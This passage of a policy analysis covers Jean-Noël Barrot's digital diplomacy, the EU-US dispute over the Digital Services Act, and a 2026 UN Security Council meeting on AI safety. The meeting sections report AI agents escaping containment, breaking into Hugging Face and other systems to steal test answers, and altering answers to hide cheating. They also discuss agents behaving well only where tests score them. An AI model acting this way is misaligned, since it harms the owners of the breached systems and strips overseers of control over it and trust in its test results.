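That December the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches involving its paid blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. Barrot had waited eleven months for a penalty, but these breaches had little to do with his complaint.

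On 23 December the Trump administration barred five Europeans from the United States. The best known was Thierry Breton, who as a commissioner had driven the Digital Services Act and negotiated the AI Act. Fortune (2025) listed the others as Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Rubio accused all five of leading efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing views they opposed.

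Breton's accusers could point to a letter he published in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Trump on X, reminding Musk of his duties under the Act. Sarah Rogers, an American under secretary of state, called the letter a threat, and the Commission said at the time that it had not agreed its timing or wording. The case against the other four is weaker, because campaign groups cannot order a platform to remove anything. They can put pressure on it, and the Global Disinformation Index rates news sites for advertisers, which can cost a site money.

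Barrot condemned the bans the next day. He wrote that Europe had adopted the Act democratically so that what is illegal offline is also illegal online, and that the law had "absolutely no extraterritorial reach", according to Reuters' *France condemns US visa ban imposed on ex-EU commissioner Breton* (2025). In a passage the ABA Journal also quoted, he said that others could not impose rules on Europeans' digital space.

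His answer is right about jurisdiction. The Act covers services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based, much as European safety rules cover imported cars. It also leaves the definition of illegal speech to other European and national laws. But Barrot went too far when he said the Act in no way concerned the United States, since most of the largest platforms are American. According to Fortune, critics in the US technology industry object that the Act forces American companies to comply with European standards and gives governments too much power over speech. A company may also apply European standards to what Americans see if it finds one worldwide moderation policy cheaper to run.

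The Commission asked Washington for an explanation and said it would respond "swiftly and decisively" if needed, DW reported. But Breton called the EU institutions "very weak, too weak" in a television interview, according to Bloomberg's *Former EU Official Hit With US Visa Ban* (2025). By February 2026 the Trump administration was preparing freedom.gov, a portal to help people get around European content rules. Human Rights Watch's *Trump’s Selective War on Censorship* (2026) sided with the Europeans on the main point, arguing that the rules are not about censorship.

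### Europe as the unknown variable

The visa bans came weeks after the United States warned in a new National Security Strategy that Europe faced "civilizational erasure". Barrot replied to the strategy in his annual address to French ambassadors on 9 January 2026. According to AFP, he said that European civilisation would not disappear but that Europe's political organisation was "in danger".

He turned this into a wider argument on 9 March, when he addressed the EU's ambassadors in Brussels (Tidey, 2026, *Europe is ‘unknown variable’ in US-China rivalry, Barrot says*). He argued that the rivalry between the United States and China could divide the world into two spheres of influence or, at worst, lead to war between nuclear powers. Neither outcome is certain, in his account, because Europe is an "unknown variable" that could change the equation, which gives both powers a reason to weaken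 it. He said China deals with member states one by one to bypass the EU institutions, while the American strategy includes "cultivating resistance" to Europe's course inside European countries.

Barrot also blamed problems within Europe. He said that Europe suffers from "deep doubt" because citizens question whether democracy protects them from economic and social upheaval, and political elites failed for years to recognise those fears. He proposed a new pact between the EU and its peoples, under which Europe would protect its borders, resist economic coercion, keep foreign interference out of its elections and respond to pressure over trade or energy.

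He gave a longer version at Columbia University in New York on 27 April, with an analogy from ancient Greece. Sparta and Athens exhausted each other in war, and Macedonia, which had meanwhile reformed its army, government and currency, overtook both. In *Europe will shape the 21st century*, Barrot (2026) wants Europe to prepare in the same way. The comparison is awkward, since Macedonia centralised authority and then conquered the Greek cities, whereas Barrot was offering other countries a partner that would respect their sovereignty. In Berlin six weeks earlier, he had chosen a better model for a union of 27 states, the Venetian republic, which he said had ruled a region for centuries through collective decisions.

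For digital sovereignty, the argument means that Europe needs both enforceable laws and its own technology. Barrot's defence of the Digital Services Act concerns the laws. At Columbia he called for an open but regulated information space where "opaque algorithms" do not dictate people's choices, and promised a European centre to help states fight disinformation. But before penalising an American platform, a government that relies on American suppliers has to consider how they, or Washington, might respond.

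He was less specific about technology. He said that Europe must invest more, and faster, in AI, quantum computing, space and green technology, and that too much of its savings flows abroad, but he named no sum or deadline. He also wanted new partnerships, such as the one with India, to reduce dependence on any single supplier, and did not call for self-sufficiency. In Berlin he had pointed to the Franco-German digital sovereignty agenda and a summit held there the previous November, but that agenda depends on industrial budgets and capital markets, which a foreign minister does not control.

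When Barrot warned of technological dependence as digital minister in 2023, he was mostly thinking of companies. By March 2026 he was describing a "race to technological domination" between two states that risked dragging Europe into their conflicts.

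## The Security Council meeting on AI and its aftermath, autumn 2026

On 23 September 2026, Barrot chaired a UN Security Council meeting in New York on AI and international security, where a scientist and three company heads briefed the members. It was his most prominent work on AI since leaving the digital ministry. Five weeks later, he explained the meeting in an essay for the French review *Le Grand Continent*.

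### Why Barrot called the meeting

*Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Barrot, 2026) traces the meeting to serious accidents that summer. Between 9 and 13 July, models from OpenAI got past the barriers that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models. Several versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, entered another company's systems without permission, although they too should have had no internet access. Both developers had already promised to make their models more secure. Barrot concludes that models can act outside the limits their designers set, and calls it naive to think governments had heard of every incident.

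His account omits some incidents. In *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, Stanciuc (2026) adds that OpenAI confirmed its agents were involved in an earlier incident in May, and that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached external systems during tests. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days.

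Barrot says that OpenAI's models went into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. If he is right, securing the answers would help prevent a repeat, but it would not stop an agent trying to learn how the test was scored. An agent that knows the scoring method may behave well only where it earns marks, which would make safety tests less reliable just as governments were being urged to depend on them.

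France could put AI before the Security Council because it held the presidency, which rotates monthly and lets its holder set the programme of meetings. France's turn comes about every fifteen months, and this one fell in September, when ministers gather in New York for the General Assembly. Jérôme Bonnafont, the French ambassador to the UN, chaired the Council that month, and Barrot took his place for the session on AI. A French diplomatic source revealed the plan on 14 September, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026).

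In the essay, Barrot writes that France judged the risk serious enough for the Council, but that he himself decided to call in the company heads. His verb, *convoquer*, can mean "summon", though the Council can only invite private citizens. Sam Altman of OpenAI came in person, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke by video link.

### What the four speakers wanted

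Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke first and most harshly. Stanciuc quotes him saying that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He told the Council that they had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. Bengio acknowledged that many people see the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour.

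All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) shows. Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one. Without a definition, a company could record a break-in as a failed experiment and tell nobody. Altman wanted fast, accurate reporting and secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other of new weaknesses. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.

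Delangue's version would burden developers the most. He suggested making them share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. His company had been the victim in July, and a victim needs those records to work out what happened. But the traces could also contain trade secrets or details useful to another attacker, so a workable scheme would need rules on who may read them.

Altman and Amodei both asked for common international standards for testing frontier models. Altman also said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it (make it pursue the goals they intend), monitor it and keep it safe. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country, including rivals, could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also suggested a system for states to check whether others were keeping their promises.

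Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, as Borenstein and Peltz reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (2026). Both executives also promoted AI's benefits. Amodei cited Anthropic's discovery of a molecular machine that might lead to a new way of editing genes.

Bengio called for governments to go beyond standards and license frontier AI. He rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down, saying the race "is the product of choices". That is true of the companies as a group, but a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Licences would deal with this problem within a country by binding all the competitors there, but they would not bind those abroad.

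Delangue instead feared what he called the "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers might outmatch defenders and a handful of companies or countries might outmatch everybody else. He proposed more open-source AI, which others can download, inspect and adapt. This conflicts with Amodei's worry about biological weapons, because a developer cannot recall a model that strangers have already copied. But outsiders can examine a closed model for faults only if its owner lets them.

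### Barrot in the chair

Barrot said the development of AI's capabilities must keep pace with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to the Chinese-language Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). He urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and oversight, and create a global system for governing AI.

Taken literally, the principle means slowing development whenever knowledge of the risks falls behind, which Bengio would have welcomed. But Barrot does not appear to have asked for a pause, an idea he had already rejected in 2023. Without one, evaluators and regulators have to work faster.

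In 2023, when France wanted only codes of conduct for foundation models, Barrot thought stricter duties were excessive. By autumn 2026, he was asking for international rules because developers' promises had not prevented that summer's incidents.

He also made two comparisons, according to Borenstein and Peltz, one of them to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Delangue told the same meeting that science-fiction imagery and talking about machines as if they were people could increase public fear, and that such stories should not drive decisions.

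The other was the atomic age. Barrot said the international community must regulate AI, "just as with the atom back then", to gain its benefits and avoid the worst. The nuclear precedent is less encouraging than he made it sound. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, twelve years after the first bombs, and France did not join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. Nuclear inspectors can also count physical material, whereas a trained model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. Bengio had told the Council in 2025 that countries that distrust each other would need new ways to verify an AI agreement, and that researchers were working on them in software and hardware.

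### Where the other powers stood

Britain's position was closest to Barrot's. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the company heads were right that preventing a disaster could not be left to them. He wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe, its developers are transparent and countries are better prepared for accidents. But he looked to the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, for common standards. It is smaller than the UN and includes every leading AI power, which may make talks quicker. However, it works by consensus, so the United States could block a British plan there too.

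The American position was the main obstacle. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, said worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure". He offered allies a share in the technology's benefits instead. Donald Trump had said the day before that the United States would reject efforts to control AI while the country competes with China.

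Washington was open to some forms of cooperation. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had just said that American and Chinese officials had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. On its face, this resembles what Amodei asked for. But an arrangement between two governments would exclude France and every other country, and Barrot had warned Europe in March about that kind of division between two powers.

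China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity, cooperation and equal weight for development and security. He was friendlier to Barrot's appeal than the American speaker was, but his reported remarks committed China to nothing specific. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI but argued that each state should set its own controls. He wanted any international dialogue to be between governments, open to all and based on consensus, which would let any participant hold up an agreement.

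A binding Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States opposed new global structures and Russia insisted on national control, so Barrot had little chance of getting rules through the Council while he chaired it. The General Assembly can pass resolutions without a veto, but they do not bind states. A treaty would bind only the countries that join it, so one without the United States would not bind the country where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

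### Was it unprecedented?

Barrot wrote that the Council had examined AI's effects on peace and security in an unprecedented way. The Council had already held three formal meetings on the subject.

| Meeting | Chair | Briefers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | James Cleverly, Britain | António Guterres, the UN secretary-general; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher |
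| December 2024 | Antony Blinken, United States | Guterres; Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University |
| September 2025 | Lee Jae-myung, South Korea | Guterres; Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford University |
| September 2026 | Barrot, France | Bengio; Altman; Amodei; Delangue |

France, Greece and South Korea had also organised an informal meeting on safe and trustworthy AI in April 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

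The Council had heard from AI companies before, including Anthropic, but not from the chief executives of the leading developers. Stanciuc cites Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, which considered this the first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Earlier meetings were broader. In 2025 Guterres spoke about autonomous weapons, disinformation and the energy that large models use, while Choi asked for smaller models that poorer countries could afford.

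Loss of control had nevertheless come up at the South Korean meeting. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of that meeting, Bengio warns about concentrated power, malicious use and AI that escapes human control, the same dangers he listed a year later. In 2025 he asked governments to prepare for them "even if their probability is small". By the 2026 meeting he had actual cases from the summer to describe, and he called the dangers "real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

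States had already disagreed in 2025, when Council members differed over whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national frameworks, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. AI executives had also appeared before political leaders earlier in 2026, before Barrot's meeting. At the G7 summit in France in June, Altman called for an "international forum" in which countries could draw up safeguards, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate*.

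The September meeting produced no binding text. It was a briefing, and the AP and Xinhua accounts describe speeches, with no resolution or vote.

### The Paris Call

Macron took the next French step on 9 November, when he gathered researchers, officials and company leaders at the Élysée Palace for talks on AI safety. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reported about 50 participants in Paris and online, including heads of government and the leaders of major AI laboratories.

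The talks led to a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It lists three points of agreement: the need for clear and predictable regulation; quick results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification; and rigorous standards for evaluating models. Policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They plan to build it on existing frameworks and support it with shared technical standards and tests that keep up with the models.

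Macron said the participants had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. Much of this matches what the four speakers had requested in New York, but it does not include the licences Bengio had proposed. The number of people at the talks does not show how many governments and companies support the text.

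Barrot's clearest contribution to the Paris Call is the Security Council meeting, which the declaration names among the efforts it builds on. Others include the G7's work on AI and the safety commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The Paris Call itself was Macron's initiative, in keeping with the usual division of labour between president and foreign minister.

Like the Seoul commitments, the Paris Call is a pledge. Barrot had complained in his essay ten days earlier that the summer's incidents happened despite the companies' promises of better security. A shared evaluation framework could still improve on such promises by giving outsiders a standard for checking developers' claims. Much of its value depends on who runs the tests and whether a bad result can delay a model's release.

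### A seat for foreign ministers

The day after the Paris talks, Barrot said the G7 had taken up AI and that this required new coordination that included foreign ministers, according to Haberler's *Fransa Dışişleri Bakanı Barrot, G7'de yapay zeka için yeni koordinasyon istedi* (2026).

The request would give his own ministry a larger role in a subject that leaders and digital ministers have mostly handled. A reasonable argument for it is that when one country's AI agents break into systems in another, the two governments need to establish quickly that it was an accident and not an attack, and foreign ministries have the contacts for that. Agreement is also easier to reach in the G7 than in the Security Council, because the G7 does not include Russia or China. But an incident channel without China would leave out the country most likely to suspect the United States of a deliberate attack,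 and the G7 includes the government that rejected global structures in September.

### Is the effort irreversible?

Barrot's boldest claim in *Le Grand Continent* is that the Council meeting began an international regulatory effort that will take time but is "irreversible". Events that autumn gave this claim some support. The Paris Call followed within seven weeks, and Britain had promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 year. On 24 November, Guterres pressed states to create a global framework for AI safety within a year, Euronews reported in *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026).

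Setting a UN deadline does not ensure that it is met, however. In September 2025 Guterres had asked for a binding ban on autonomous weapons by 2026, and on the eve of Barrot's meeting he was still warning of "killer robots". His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will be responsible for the new deadline.

International work on AI safety has gone backwards before. The Bletchley and Seoul summits made safety their main subject, but the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris summit, and the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* described a stark change in how governments talked about safety. Nineteen months later, Britain was asking for global standards. Governments could change their minds again just as quickly, and nothing agreed in the autumn of 2026 would stop them, so Barrot's word describes a hope.

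France's policy could also change. Barrot was still foreign minister when he spoke about the G7 in November, but the country elects a new president in spring 2027, and Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term. The winner will decide France's policy on AI diplomacy and may choose someone other than Barrot to represent it. Britain's G20 talks will be only a few months old by then.
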